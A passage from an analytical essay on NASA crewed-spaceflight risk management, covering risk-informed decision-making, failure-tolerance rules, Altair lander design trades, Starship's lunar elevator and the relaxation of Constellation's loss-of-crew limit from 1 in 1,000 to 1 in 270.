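Systems engineers write the requirements after the selection, using the performance commitments as a guide, and they may choose tougher or easier values. For the mission with aerocapture and simple instruments, the performance commitment is 6.8 months of data at a risk tolerance of 10% and 7.8 months at 12%. If the engineers require 7.8 months, the project starts with roughly a 12% risk of missing its requirement, even though the decision-maker had accepted 10%. Analysts are supposed to check for such gaps and report them.

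CRM then starts from the initial risk and the list of main risks from the selection. The project gets a schedule for reducing, or "burning down", the risk of missing each requirement. For the data requirement, the risk might fall from 12% at the start to 8% at the preliminary design review and 3% before launch (the last two figures are invented). NASA (2011) combined RIDM and CRM in one handbook, in which CRM is a cycle of five steps: identify, analyze, plan, track and control. The team looks for new risks, works out how much each adds to the chance of missing a requirement, decides on a response and checks whether it works.

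When a team finds a serious risk that it cannot reduce within the existing requirements, it must pass the problem up to a more senior manager. The manager can relax the requirement so that work on the same design continues, or keep it and send the team back through RIDM, which may lead to a different design. Dezfuli and colleagues want a fresh risk analysis in such cases, partly to guard against the sunk-cost trap.

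Under this procedure, a requirement is much less of a pass-or-fail test than its wording suggests. When a program cannot meet its required number, someone more senior must decide what to do, and may choose to change the number.

### Can deliberation correct a bad analysis?

Deliberation can correct a model if a participant knows something the analysts left out and the others listen. NASA had such people in the 1980s, when its working engineers thought the Shuttle was about a thousand times riskier than its managers did. An open discussion between the two groups could have greatly improved the official estimate. The handbook recommends including people with opposing views in deliberations, since partisans are good at finding flaws in each other's ideas.

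Deliberation is much less useful for correcting an error that everyone shares. Shuttle officials had grown used to the leaking seals and the falling foam, and a recorded debate among the same people might well have left them just as comfortable with both.

The handbook's technical safeguards have a similar limit, in that they help with weaknesses people already suspect. Experts can adjust a model's results for suspected bias. In one illustration, they judge it 95% likely that an engine will produce more thrust than a deliberately pessimistic model predicts. Analysts can also vary their assumptions to see whether the preferred alternative changes, and rate the credibility of their models on a NASA scale. Dezfuli and colleagues warn that a poor analysis can still lead to poor decisions if people think too highly of it.

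The Planet X example contains an error of its own. The alternative with engines and simple instruments has a cost commitment of $576 million at a tolerance of 27%, which implies at least a 26% chance of exceeding $500 million, but the handbook's table of constraint risks gives that chance as 22%. If the commitment is right, this alternative exceeds the budget at the agreed tolerance, and the deliberators should have rejected it too, leaving only aerocapture with simple instruments. The discrepancy does no harm in a teaching example, but it shows that an inconsistency large enough to change a decision can survive review, since fourteen specialists commented on the handbook's first draft.

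The example also shows how deliberators can relax a risk tolerance to keep an alternative. At the agreed tolerance of 10%, they can commit to only 4.9 months of data from aerocapture with advanced instruments, which is below the 6-month minimum. They calculate that a tolerance of 12% would raise this to 6.0 months, decide that 12% is not much different from 10%, and keep the alternative under consideration. They later reject it on cost. Their reasoning is fair in this case, since 10% is not a special threshold. But the same reasoning could justify moving from 12% to 14%, and they considered a higher tolerance only after they had seen which alternative would fail.

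The handbook therefore openly gives decision-makers considerable room to prefer cost and schedule. These are two of the four headings, and nothing in the process guarantees that P(LOC) will outweigh them. Deliberators may also consider whether an alternative preserves in-house expertise or supports a regional economy. In 2010 the agency was still developing its safety thresholds. Dezfuli and colleagues thought it difficult to set a limit on life safety in advance, although they counted life safety among NASA's top priorities in every case.

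A purely calculated rule would still have this problem, because somebody would have to decide how much money a given reduction in P(LOC) is worth. Under RIDM, the decision-maker must at least put that preference in writing, where critics can find it. This protection is modest, because the person who made the choice also writes the justification. The handbook lets decision-makers adjust their tolerances as they deliberate. NASA could strengthen the protection by having them fix their tolerances in writing before they see any results.

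### Version 2.0 and risk leadership

NASA still uses risk-informed decision-making. *NPR 8000.4C*, the current version of NASA's risk management directive, took effect in April 2022 and is due to expire in April 2027. Like its 2008 predecessor, it defines risk management as risk-informed decision-making and continuous risk management. It also has a section on individual accountability for accepting risk.

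*NASA Risk Management Handbook*, version 2.0 (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024), replaced the 2011 handbook. It keeps the three parts of RIDM but renames performance commitments "performance targets". The final step now includes both selecting an alternative and accepting its risk. The new handbook also adds guidance on unknown and underappreciated risk, including how to estimate the margins needed to cover it. This guidance addresses a serious weakness of the 2010 method, in which a commitment reflected only the uncertainties that analysts had put into the model.

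The largest change is the emphasis on "risk leadership", which NASA calls a fundamental tenet of its risk management culture. According to NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025), senior managers are supposed to state how much risk they are willing to take to meet particular objectives and divide that risk among the organizations doing the work. In 2023 the agency appointed an Agency Risk Management Officer to promote the idea, though it acknowledges having no formal risk management program office.

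Risk leadership gives managers more discretion. In guidance from March 2025, NASA expected it to help the agency move away from judging safety largely by compliance with prescribed requirements. Administrator Jared Isaacman took a similar position in a directive reproduced by NASA Watch, keeping safety "at the forefront" but saying that some risks are worth taking.

The 2010 handbook allowed a novel design to be exempt from a fixed engineering standard if its designers could show with confidence that it met the standard's purpose by other means. This gives designers more freedom, but it also makes the case for their design depend much more on risk analysis. Such analysis can miss most of the risk in a new vehicle, as it would have for the first Shuttle flight.

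## Failure-tolerance rules and the design of lunar landers

NASA's human-rating standard also contains rules that engineers can apply without estimating probabilities. The most important concerns failure tolerance, the number of failures a system can suffer without a catastrophe. To check it, engineers assume that a part has failed and work out whether the crew would survive.

### Backups, margins and escape

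A system with zero failure tolerance, which engineers also call single-string, has no backup, so one failure can kill the crew. A system with one-failure tolerance can safely lose any one part, and one with two-failure tolerance can lose any two. The hypothetical capsule from the first section has two controllers to release its parachutes, so the release system tolerates one failure. But the capsule has no backup if the canopies tear, so the landing as a whole has zero failure tolerance.

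NASA's current technical standard applies the same idea to human error (NASA, 2023). One accidental action by an astronaut or flight controller must not cause a catastrophe, even when another system has already failed.

Some parts, such as the pressure hull and heat shield, cannot have a backup. For these, engineers use an approach called design for minimum risk, in which they make the part stronger than it needs to be, control its manufacture closely, test examples well beyond normal use and inspect the finished item. NASA exempts the main structure, the walls of pressure vessels and pressurized lines from the failure-tolerance rule if designers follow approved standards and margins. It can also exempt other hazards that backups cannot control, but only if the technical authorities and the director of Johnson Space Center agree.

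The crew must also be able to override the spacecraft's automation. According to *HR-42*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, this covers automated decisions such as starting an abort or changing the vehicle's configuration, except when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

Launch aborts have their own requirement and do not count towards failure tolerance, because by the time an escape system pulls a capsule off an exploding rocket, the catastrophe has already happened, even if everyone survives. Ending a mission early with the normal systems does count towards failure tolerance. Risk analysts do count aborts when they estimate the danger to the crew. In the invented capsule, the escape system cut the risk from rocket failure tenfold, but it would not help the rocket meet the failure-tolerance rule.

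### From two failures to at least one

NASA sets its human-rating policy in a directive, NPR 8705.2. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a 2011 NASA presentation, compares the directive's first three versions and an earlier document from Johnson Space Center. The table adds the current standard.

| Year | Document | Equipment failures the crew must survive | Human errors the crew must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
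| 1998 | JSC-28354 | Two, or one where two is impractical | No rule |
| 2003 | NPR 8705.2 | Two | Two of any kind |
| 2005 | Version A | Two, with exceptions | Two accidental actions |
| 2008 | Version B | At least one; analysis sets the level | At least one accidental action; analysis sets the level |
| 2023 | NASA-STD-8719.29 | At least one; analysis sets the level | At least one accidental action; analysis sets the level |

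Version A allowed exceptions where a second backup was impractical or no longer reduced risk, or where engineers applied design for minimum risk. They had to start from two-failure tolerance and justify each departure from it.

This caused trouble in Constellation, NASA's program of the late 2000s to return astronauts to the Moon. Its engineers read the rule very strictly. Teams working on the Orion capsule gave their separate systems three or four redundant strings each, which made an already overweight spacecraft heavier. Launch records also suggested that going from zero to one failure tolerance greatly improved a rocket's reliability, while going from one to two often improved it very little.

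Version B saved weight by letting Orion's designers start from one-failure tolerance and add backups where the mission or the reliability targets called for them. They still gave the key high-risk systems two-failure tolerance, including avionics (the flight computers, data networks and their connections to sensors and actuators). In some critical systems with only one-failure tolerance, they cross-connected the strings so the parts still working could keep the system partly running after a second failure.

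NASA kept a fixed minimum because it could not validate a design that was based on reliability analysis alone. Its independent safety panel welcomed version B but, as Groen reports, thought the new approach would work only if everyone agreed on what "sufficiently safe" meant. NASA later added probabilistic criteria to the directive.

The abort requirement changed in the opposite direction, from a probability to a rule. In 1998, NASA wanted a better than 99% chance that every crew would return safely over the whole life of a program, which for 100 flights would mean a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per flight. NASA also wanted escape systems to work 99% of the time. Later studies indicated that this escape-system target was probably unachievable, and conditions during an abort were hard to quantify, so NASA dropped the target in 2003. Version B instead listed failures that the crew must be able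 to escape during ascent, including a complete loss of thrust and a loss of control.

Version C of NASA's directive *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017) took effect in July 2017. In December 2023, the agency moved the technical rules into a separate standard without changing them. Designers must therefore still ensure that systems can tolerate at least one failure, and use an integrated design and safety analysis to decide where more tolerance is worthwhile.

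### Altair: a lander designed without backups

Constellation's lunar lander, Altair, was the most thorough attempt to use such an analysis to shape a spacecraft's design from the start. It had to carry four people to the surface for a week, along with 500 kg of payload. It could weigh no more than 45,000 kg, including propellant, when it left for the Moon.

NASA projects usually begin with a full list of requirements and design a vehicle to meet them. If the vehicle is too heavy, engineers struggle to decide what to remove. *Altair Lunar Lander Development Status* (Laurini and Connolly, 2009) describes the opposite approach. The Altair team first designed a vehicle that could complete the mission if nothing went wrong, with no backups and no provision for emergencies. They then added safety in steps and recorded how much mass each addition required. *The Altair Design and Minimum Functionality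 Approach* had already made clear in 2008 that the initial design was not meant to be acceptably safe.

| Design | Purpose of the step | Ascent module (kg) | Descent module (kg) | Unallocated mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum vehicle | Do the mission and nothing more | 5,340 | 33,976 | 331 |
| Revised minimum vehicle | Save structural mass | 5,075 | 32,718 | 3,652 |
| Safety upgrade | Reduce loss-of-crew risk | 5,300 | 33,845 | 1,671 |
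| Reliability upgrade | Reduce loss-of-mission risk | 6,494 | 33,483 | 1,254 |

The last column lists the mass left after subtracting the vehicle's mass and a reserve for growth. The first design had almost none. Engineers then lightened the descent module's structure and replaced a separate living module with a small airlock, which left more than three tonnes available.

At that point the estimated P(LOC) was 1 in 6. The team listed specific hazards, from the landing gear to the ascent engine, and studied ways to reduce each one. For each option, the team estimated the change in risk and the added mass. In life support, the main causes of crew risk were oxygen supply and carbon dioxide control, according to *Altair Lander Life Support* (2009).

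An example with invented figures shows why the ratio matters. Suppose that a full backup carbon dioxide scrubber weighs 60 kg and lowers P(LOC) by 0.009. A simple emergency scrubber, which lasts just long enough for the crew to get back to Orion, weighs 15 kg and lowers P(LOC) by 0.008. The full backup removes slightly more risk, but the emergency scrubber removes more than three times as much per kilogram. Choosing the emergency scrubber leaves 45 kg for protection against another hazard.

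The safety upgrade reduced Altair's P(LOC) from 1 in 6 to 1 in 206, close to its requirement of 1 in 250. Connolly (2013) reports in *Key Challenges and Opportunities in Developing the Altair Lunar Lander* that the upgrade added about 1,300 kg, and that the team used another 680 kg to make the design more mature. On average, the upgrade added 80 kg for each percentage point of risk it removed. Closing the remaining gap to 1 in 250 would surely have taken much more than the 7 kg this average implies, because the designers had already made the improvements that reduced risk most per kilogram.

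In the next cycle, the team worked on reducing the chance of mission failure, which was limited to 1 in 75. The changes included a third flight computer and backup valves for the ascent engine. The three modules together grew by about 950 kg, but unallocated mass fell by only 417 kg because the reserve also shrank.

Laurini and Connolly concluded that full redundancy was usually the heaviest way to reduce crew risk and frequently not the most effective. More reliable parts, extra testing or a backup of a different kind often worked better. Five aerospace companies that NASA hired to repeat the exercise used their own versions of the method and found it sound. But the method was slow, with the first three cycles taking about two years, and the basic layout had to stay fixed throughout to keep the comparisons valid.

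The 1 in 206 estimate is also less reliable than the comparisons behind it. According to a note on Connolly's charts, it rests on simplified models and identified risks. NASA never built Altair, but if the lander had had as much unknown and underappreciated risk, relative to its known risk, as the first Shuttle flight, its actual P(LOC) would have been about 1 in 59. The gap between 1 in 206 and 1 in 250 is tiny by comparison.

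When the model's results conflicted with engineering experience, the designers examined the model to see why. Sometimes they changed it, and sometimes they accepted that their intuition was wrong.

### What each method can miss

A failure-tolerance rule is much easier to enforce than a probability, because the presence of a backup, such as a second valve, is much harder to dispute than a failure rate. A company that wants to avoid adding a backup can adjust a doubtful failure rate until its P(LOC) looks acceptable, and a reviewer may struggle to prove that the new rate is wrong.

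But the rules still need interpretation, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a pressure suit satisfies them. NASA's current standard gives suits worn during re-entry, in case the cabin loses pressure, as an example of a backup that differs from the primary system. It then lists launch and entry suits among the emergency equipment that cannot count towards failure tolerance.

A rule can also waste mass. Every backup needs wiring, power and a way to detect when to switch over, and according to the standard, this complexity may make the whole vehicle less safe. In the Shuttle study, for example, a spare power unit could have increased the risk. The rule is the same for a failure expected once in a hundred flights as for one expected once in a million, so designers who follow it mechanically may protect against both equally.

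Common cause failure is a hard test for both methods. In the earlier example of a hypothetical capsule, each parachute controller fails 1 time in 100, and a single cause disables all of them at once 1 time in 2,000.

| Controllers | Failure tolerance on paper | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability including the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Zero | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two identical | One | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
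| Three identical | Two | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

The first backup removes 94% of the risk. The third controller removes only about a sixth of what remains, although it formally raises the system from one-failure to two-failure tolerance. Someone who counted controllers without calculating the risk would think the third as valuable as the second. A backup of a different design would be a better choice. If it shared no weaknesses with the first controller, it could fail as often as 1 time in 20 and still reduce the total risk to 0.0005.

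The calculation's accuracy depends on the shared-cause estimate, which NASA's analysts mostly take from nuclear power plants. An analyst who left out the shared cause would put the risk with three controllers at one in a million, about 500 times too low. A reviewer applying the rule properly could catch this without any data, by looking for one event that would disable every controller. The standard gives the example of several power supplies whose cables all run through the same conduit, where one cut would disable them all even if their designs were quite different.

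Software makes the problem worse, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. NASA's *HR-31*, another page of the software handbook, describes how all the computers running the same code can meet the same unexpected condition and fail at once. Restarting them may take longer than the crew has. The Shuttle's designers worried that one error could stop all four of its main computers, so they added a fifth with independently written software for ascent and re-entry.

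NASA required such a backup on all new crewed vehicles in 2003, allowed alternatives in 2005 and dropped the absolute requirement in 2008. Constellation's engineers then judged the risk too low to justify the expense for the Ares rocket, which would fly only briefly and had less code. For Orion, they wanted a backup that ran different software on different hardware and could keep the crew alive until the main system recovered.

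This seems a sensible division, but it rests on estimates of how often software fails, which are among the least reliable inputs to a PRA, so NASA is strict about such failures today. Careful programming is mandatory, but it alone does not count as controlling a catastrophic hazard. Designers must provide a backup that would survive the error, show that the software can recover in time, or request a formal variance and explain why NASA should accept the risk.

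### Starship's elevator and manual controls

The same arguments apply to the lunar lander that SpaceX is developing for Artemis, NASA's current Moon program. It is a version of the company's Starship and stands 171 feet (52 meters) tall. The astronauts will live near the top and ride an external elevator to the ground.

According to the inspector general's March 2026 report, quoted by Spaceflight Now, the elevator sits about 115 feet (35 meters) above the ground, and a crew on the surface would have no other way back in if it failed. NASA also has no way to rescue them. The cabin of Blue Origin's competing lander is only six feet up, so the crew can use stairs.

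The report compares the elevator with the rule requiring at least single failure tolerance. *The Mars Tax*, an opinion article in The Space Review, goes further and states that the proposed elevator fails the rule. That may be too strong, because SpaceX is designing the elevator with redundant mechanisms, so the loss of one motor, for instance, need not strand the crew. But spare motors would not help if the platform jammed on its rails, and lunar dust or a tilted landing could disable several mechanisms together. Slopes near the Moon's south pole reach 20 degrees, while NASA requires the lander to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. A second way into the lander that shared nothing with the elevator would protect against all these failures. NASA is tracking the elevator as a top risk and working with SpaceX to find one.

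There is a reasonable case for waiting for risk estimates before adding an alternative entrance. It would add mass and complexity, and the same effort might remove more risk from the engines or the landing system. The website New Space Economy reports that current estimates put Starship within NASA's loss-of-crew limits for the landing missions. A strict test based on P(LOC) alone would therefore allow the elevator.

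Nobody has good data on how elevators perform on the Moon. SpaceX must first land a Starship there without a crew, but SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS, Raises Concerns About Crew* (2026) notes that this test vehicle does not have to carry an elevator. Any estimate of how often the elevator jams will come from tests on Earth and engineering judgment. The failure-tolerance rule deserves more weight here, at least until somebody has operated the elevator in lunar dust on a slope.

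The second dispute is about NASA's requirement that the crew be able to take manual control of the lander. NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* confirms that the agency and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship's design meets this requirement during descent. As of March 2026, NASA rated the trend as worsening. The inspector general warned that without an agreement before the critical design review, which settles the detailed design, automation might become the only way to land. The alternative would be a late and expensive redesign, and SpaceX might then ask for a waiver.

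NASA waived the manual-control requirement for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule. SpaceX had flown a cargo version for years before Crew Dragon carried people, but it will have no comparable record with a lunar Starship. The inspector general recommended that NASA study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed.

Past flights provide some evidence for each side. The crews of all six Apollo landings used manual control, which suggests that astronauts need it for landing in particular. The Saturn rockets and the Shuttle also let crews steer manually during ascent, but by 2011 no crew had done so. Newer landing sensors can detect craters and boulders, which Apollo's computers could not. Pilots can also make mistakes that an automatic system would not, so a risk model might well estimate a lower risk for automation in a normal landing.

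Such a model would be least helpful if the automation failed in a way its designers had not imagined, and manual control exists largely for that case. The manual control would have to be independent enough of the automation to survive the failure. The software handbook warns that an astronaut who overrides the automation through part of the same faulty software may have no working control. Adding a hand controller to Starship might therefore satisfy the wording of the rule but still leave the crew dependent on the software that had failed.

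## Constellation: a requirement relaxed from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270

Constellation was supposed to send crews to the International Space Station before sending any to the Moon. An Ares I rocket would launch them in an Orion capsule, which would stay docked for up to 210 days and then bring them home under parachutes. The program at first allowed a P(LOC) of 1 in 1,000 for this mission. By July 2010 it had raised the limit to 1 in 270, 3.7 times as high.

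### Where the 1 in 1,000 came from

The fullest account of the change is in the minutes of a July 2010 meeting of ASAP, NASA's independent safety panel. The 1 in 1,000 figure dates from May 2004, when NASA's Astronaut Office asked for that limit on the risk of losing the crew of the Shuttle's successor. The request concerned launch systems, and the figure covered the climb to orbit.

In the 2005 study that selected Constellation's vehicles, NASA promised a system ten times safer than the Shuttle. The Shuttle's risk of losing a crew was roughly 1 in 100, so the target was again 1 in 1,000. But the study left out Orion's seven months in orbit, which greatly increased its exposure to debris. The program adopted 1 in 1,000 anyway. By March 2009 it had found that its design could not meet that requirement, and NASA relaxed it to 1 in 270. Analysts then estimated the design's risk at 1 in 231,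 slightly above the new limit.

Outsiders could easily have missed how far Constellation's design was from the planned safety level. In December 2009, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the proposal to replace Constellation's space station flights with commercial ones. The briefing paper, printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Ensuring the Safety of Human Spaceflight* (2010), included the question of how the government could ensure "that no reduction in planned safety levels occurred" if it cancelled its own system. By then, the program had known for at least eight months that its design would not reach those levels.

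The safety of the rocket, Ares I, was also in dispute. In July 2009 Joseph Fragola, a reliability analyst, showed a chart of launcher safety to the Augustine Committee, which was reviewing the country's human spaceflight plans. NASA Watch's *Hanley Changes His Story on Ares 1 Safety Again* reproduced another version, which Fragola's firm had prepared but not used, in which Ares I falls short of a line labelled "Target from Crew Memo". When a committee member asked where Ares I belonged, Fragola pointed to a region above the line. If the unused chart was right, Constellation missed the astronauts' figure even for the climb to orbit, so the long stay can't be the whole explanation. But an unused chart on a site critical of the program is weak evidence, and the breakdown of Orion's risk is more informative.

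### What kept Orion at 1 in 231

According to the panel's minutes, micrometeoroids and orbital debris (MMOD), small, fast particles that can puncture a spacecraft, accounted for 35% of the estimated risk. The parachutes accounted for another 27%.

| Change to the assessed design | Resulting P(LOC) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 231 |
| Halve the parachute risk | 1 in 267 |
| Halve the debris risk | 1 in 280 |
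| Halve both | 1 in 335 |
| Remove the parachute risk entirely | 1 in 316 |
| Remove the debris risk entirely | 1 in 355 |
| Remove both entirely | 1 in 608 |

The probability of losing the crew was about 1 in 660 from debris and about 1 in 860 from the parachutes. Either risk alone exceeded the limit of 1 in 1,000. Together they accounted for about four fifths of Orion's excess over the limit, and everything else, including the rocket, accounted for the rest. Even with perfect parachutes and no debris in orbit, engineers would have had to cut the remaining risk by 39% to meet the limit.

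The new limit was much easier to meet. Halving the debris risk would have been enough, and halving the parachute risk would have missed it by no more than a rounding error.

More shielding against debris would have added weight to a capsule that was already too heavy, but the parachutes were still in development. NASASpaceflight's *Constellation Program Outlines CEV Parachute Upgrades for Orion Capsule* (2009) describes planned upgrades and further drop tests, after the first test failed in July 2008 because a "programmer" parachute did not put the test capsule where it was supposed to be. NASA also had specialists from outside the program assess the design's reliability, and Kelly published the results in November 2010 in *Constellation Program Crew Exploration Vehicle Parachute Assembly System Independent Design Reliability Assessment*. A high risk estimate for a half-tested parachute partly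 reflects ignorance, which a program can reduce by paying for more drop tests. So there was probably some room to improve on 1 in 231 without adding much weight.

### A panel that can advise but not decide

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP) in 1968, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a ground test. The panel's *Annual Report for 2009* (2010) gives its mandate as advising NASA's Administrator on safety. In 2005 Congress widened this mandate to cover management and culture, and required the panel to report to Congress every year. The panel meets four times a year, and its charter, reprinted in its *First Quarterly Report* (2005), requires it to report urgent findings immediately.

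The panel acts mainly by issuing numbered recommendations. It cannot stop a flight or change a requirement, and it does not normally carry out detailed technical studies of its own. NASA answers the recommendations in writing, and the panel then closes each one or keeps it open and asks for more. In 2010 the panel had eight members, led by Joseph Dyer, a retired vice admiral. It received answers to 41 recommendations that year and closed 27.

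NASA can reject a recommendation with little consequence. In 2009 the panel recommended that NASA match the seniority of the manager who accepts a risk to the size of that risk. NASA replied in April 2010 that its policies already contained the suggested changes and that it considered the matter closed. Seven weeks later, the panel agreed to close it.

By 2010 ASAP had been pressing NASA for years to state how much total risk it would accept. In a 2006 recommendation, which Groen reproduces, the panel complained that the debate before a recent Shuttle launch had concentrated on two of 569 known hazards that could destroy the vehicle. Nobody had assessed the overall chance of a catastrophe. Early in 2009 the panel asked NASA to set acceptable risk levels for the whole agency, with confidence intervals, and to share them with companies that might one day fly astronauts. It suggested Constellation's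 existing limits as a starting point. At about that time, the program was finding that Orion could not meet its limit for station flights. NASA eventually adopted Constellation's relaxed limit as its standard for these flights.

### The objection, and a disagreement within the panel

In recommendation 2010-03-01, adopted at the July 2010 meeting, the panel asked NASA to reconsider its loss-of-crew limits and determine whether they represented the best safety that future spacecraft could reasonably provide. It also asked the agency to keep all of a program's requirements in one place and to tell people faster when they changed.

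The critics, Dyer and another member, John Frost, argued that programs drift towards whatever threshold they are given, so a lenient threshold produces a vehicle that is only just good enough. They also thought that NASA had based the standard on a weak design.

George Nield, who then ran the Federal Aviation Administration's office for commercial spaceflight, disagreed. He wanted the threshold set near the level of safety that vehicles had already demonstrated, with a more ambitious goal beyond it. By then the Shuttle had been lost about once in every 66 flights, so a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would have been about fifteen times stricter than anything NASA had shown it could achieve.

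Constellation offers some support for the idea of drift. Orion's estimated risk of losing the crew was 1 in 231, against a limit of 1 in 270. The Altair team reached 1 in 206, against a limit of 1 in 250, and then turned to the chance of mission failure. Both estimates ended up close to the limit but slightly over it. Two vehicles from one program are limited evidence, however, particularly since NASA chose Orion's limit after it knew roughly what the design could do.

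Nield's view fits the history of the original limit better. Constellation had a demanding limit for several years, and NASA relaxed it when the design fell short. NASA is supposed to give up on a design that misses a threshold. If no vehicle has come anywhere near the threshold, officials who don't want to cancel every design or ignore their own rule will probably relax it. An ambitious goal has the opposite weakness, because a program can miss it indefinitely without consequences.

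In its *Annual Report for 2010* (2011), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel welcomed NASA's new scheme, in which designers would build to 1 in 270, between a threshold of 1 in 150 and a long-term goal of 1 in 750. It agreed that such criteria are "not a binary decision gate" between safe and unsafe, but it found the numbers too weak. The panel had expected a modern capsule to improve more on the Shuttle, a complicated, thirty-year-old design with no abort system. It also worried that NASA might be setting the standard for another thirty years.

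This complaint partly holds even with a generous allowance for Orion's long stay in orbit. Without any debris risk, Orion's risk would have been 1 in 355, making it about four times safer than the Shuttle, which analysts put at 1 in 85 in 2009. A tenfold improvement would have meant 1 in 850. The comparison also favors Orion, because the Shuttle's figure includes the debris risk on its own shorter missions.

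The panel's other argument is less convincing. The panel concluded that designs need a large margin because a calculated limit leaves out unknown hazards, which historically made up most of the risk of human spaceflight. It was right about the unknown hazards. If Orion had met its limit of 1 in 270 but had the same ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk as the first Shuttle flight, its actual risk would have been about 1 in 77.

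But a tougher limit on calculated risk mainly makes engineers reduce the hazards they know about. If they had brought the known risk down to 1 in 1,000 and left the rest untouched, the actual risk would have fallen only from 1 in 77 to about 1 in 97. Something similar had happened to the Shuttle before the Challenger accident. Flight tests, sturdier parts and a good escape system protect against surprises more directly under either limit.

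### NASA's answer

Recommendation 2010-03-01 was still open when the panel reported to Congress in January 2011. By then the panel had also recommended that NASA publish the threshold, the design figure and the goal together, and write the goal into contracts. This was a sensible response to the worry about drift, because a company that sees only the lowest acceptable standard has little reason to aim higher.

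According to the status list in the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Recommendations*, NASA responded to both parts of recommendation 2010-03-01 on 3 May 2011, more than nine months after the meeting. The panel replied on 14 December 2011, and the list marks both parts as closed without giving reasons. About 40 recommendations, some from 2008, have that same reply date, so the panel seems to have been clearing a backlog.

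The closure left the requirement at 1 in 270, despite the critics' objections, and NASA later used the same number for the commercial capsules. The panel did not propose a number of its own. Six weeks after the closure, in NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases Annual Report* (2012), Dyer acknowledged that the panel had asked "How safe is safe enough?" without answering it.

Missing the relaxed limit does not seem to have delayed the program's reviews. The month the panel objected, Lockheed Martin's *Orion Crew Exploration Vehicle Passes Key NASA Milestone* (2010) announced that the capsule had completed the first phase of its human-rating safety review. NASA's reviewers examined the potentially catastrophic failures and how the design dealt with them, and their approval let Orion proceed towards its critical design review. The threat to the program in 2010 came from the White House's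 proposal to cancel it.

### A correction or a retreat?

The case for correcting the 1 in 1,000 figure is strong. Neither the astronauts nor the 2005 study had allowed for the months in orbit, and before the program adopted the figure, nobody seems to have calculated how safe a capsule could be over 210 days. Keeping it would have meant cancelling Orion, shortening its stay or granting a permanent waiver.

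It is harder to say whether 1 in 270 was the right replacement. It required only a 14% reduction in risk from the existing design, which looks like a standard written around Orion. But an honest attempt to find the best achievable figure would also have started from the best available design and ended up fairly close to it.

The most useful evidence would be a list of the safety improvements that Orion's engineers considered and rejected, with the weight, cost and risk reduction of each. Altair's designers compared their options this way. If the remaining options for Orion were all very heavy or expensive, 1 in 270 was near the practical limit. If engineers dropped a cheap improvement to the parachutes or the shielding once the looser number no longer required it, Dyer and Frost were right. It would also help to know whether NASA derived 1 in 270 from several possible designs or only from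 Orion. In its 2010 report, the panel asked for much the same thing, a "formalized and documented rationale for the levels selected".

*Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that Donald McErlean, who had been on the panel in 2010, later told a meeting that Boeing and SpaceX were both having trouble reaching 1 in 270 with their commercial capsules. He called the uncertainty over their estimates the program's number one safety concern. The companies designed their capsules separately and with newer technology, and a limit tailored to one weak design should be easy for better ones to meet. Their difficulty is therefore partial evidence against the charge that NASA had chosen a lenient limit to suit Orion. It also makes 1 in 1,000 look even less realistic for a seven-month mission.

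On this evidence, the change was mostly a correction. NASA's main failures were adopting 1 in 1,000 before anyone had checked it against the mission, and then replacing it without documenting a rationale the panel could use to judge the new number.

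## The agency's safety thresholds and goals of 2011

NASA first set agency-wide limits on crew risk in 2011, in a decision memorandum from its Administrator about flights to the space station. The memorandum set a safety threshold, which is the highest crew risk that NASA will tolerate in a new vehicle, and a safety goal, which is the lower risk that NASA expects the vehicle to reach as it matures. When ASAP described the scheme in January 2011, the threshold was 1 in 150 for a whole mission and the goal was 1 in 750. Designers were to build to 1 in 270, the relaxed limit from the Constellation program.

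### What the policy requires

The panel had asked for such a policy early in 2009, in recommendation 2009-01-02a, after NASA let designers use risk analysis to decide how many backups a system needed. The panel liked this change to the human-rating directive, NPR 8705.2, because it made engineers look for risks early and left them free to find better designs. But the directive let each program decide what was safe enough. In the full text, which Groen reproduces, the panel worried most about vehicles from outside NASA, such as those of private companies or other countries, whose makers might follow quite different standards.

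NASA responded by adding a clause to the directive that required every crewed system to meet, "with a specified degree of certainty", probabilistic criteria derived from the agency's thresholds and goals. According to a 2014 paper by Dezfuli and colleagues, the 2011 memorandum required analysts to assess station flights with the same kind of PRA used for the Shuttle, the station and Constellation, and to compare the mean P(LOC) with the limits.

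A limit on the mean risk is easier to meet than a requirement of high certainty that the true risk is within the same limit. The two hypothetical vehicles from the first section, one familiar and one novel, both have a mean P(LOC) of 1 in 270, which is better than the threshold of 1 in 150. Yet there is an 11% chance that the familiar vehicle's true risk is worse than 1 in 150, and a 13% chance for the novel one. If NASA had required 90% certainty, it would have had to reject both. The panel had asked for confidence intervals, which a limit on the mean doesn't provide.

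The directive also states that, because the analysis depends on assumptions, calculated values are "not in themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe". Meeting the criteria can therefore be only one part of the case that a vehicle is safe.

On paper, the threshold can only be grounds for rejecting a vehicle. NASA uses it as a criterion when deciding whether to acquire one, and Groen's chart labels anything above it "intolerable", but a vehicle below it still has to satisfy the engineering standards, hazard reviews and tests. A program that has not reached the goal must keep actively improving safety, but the directive doesn't set a deadline or a rate of progress.

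The policy also left open which version of a vehicle analysts should assess. Groen listed three possibilities: the vehicle on its first flight, the vehicle after flights have proved that it works, and the mature design, in which only uncontrollable risks remain. Past programs had assumed a mature design, which is reasonable for judging a vehicle against the goal. But the threshold is meant for the first flights, when the risk is usually much higher.

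### Meeting the minimum and being ASARP

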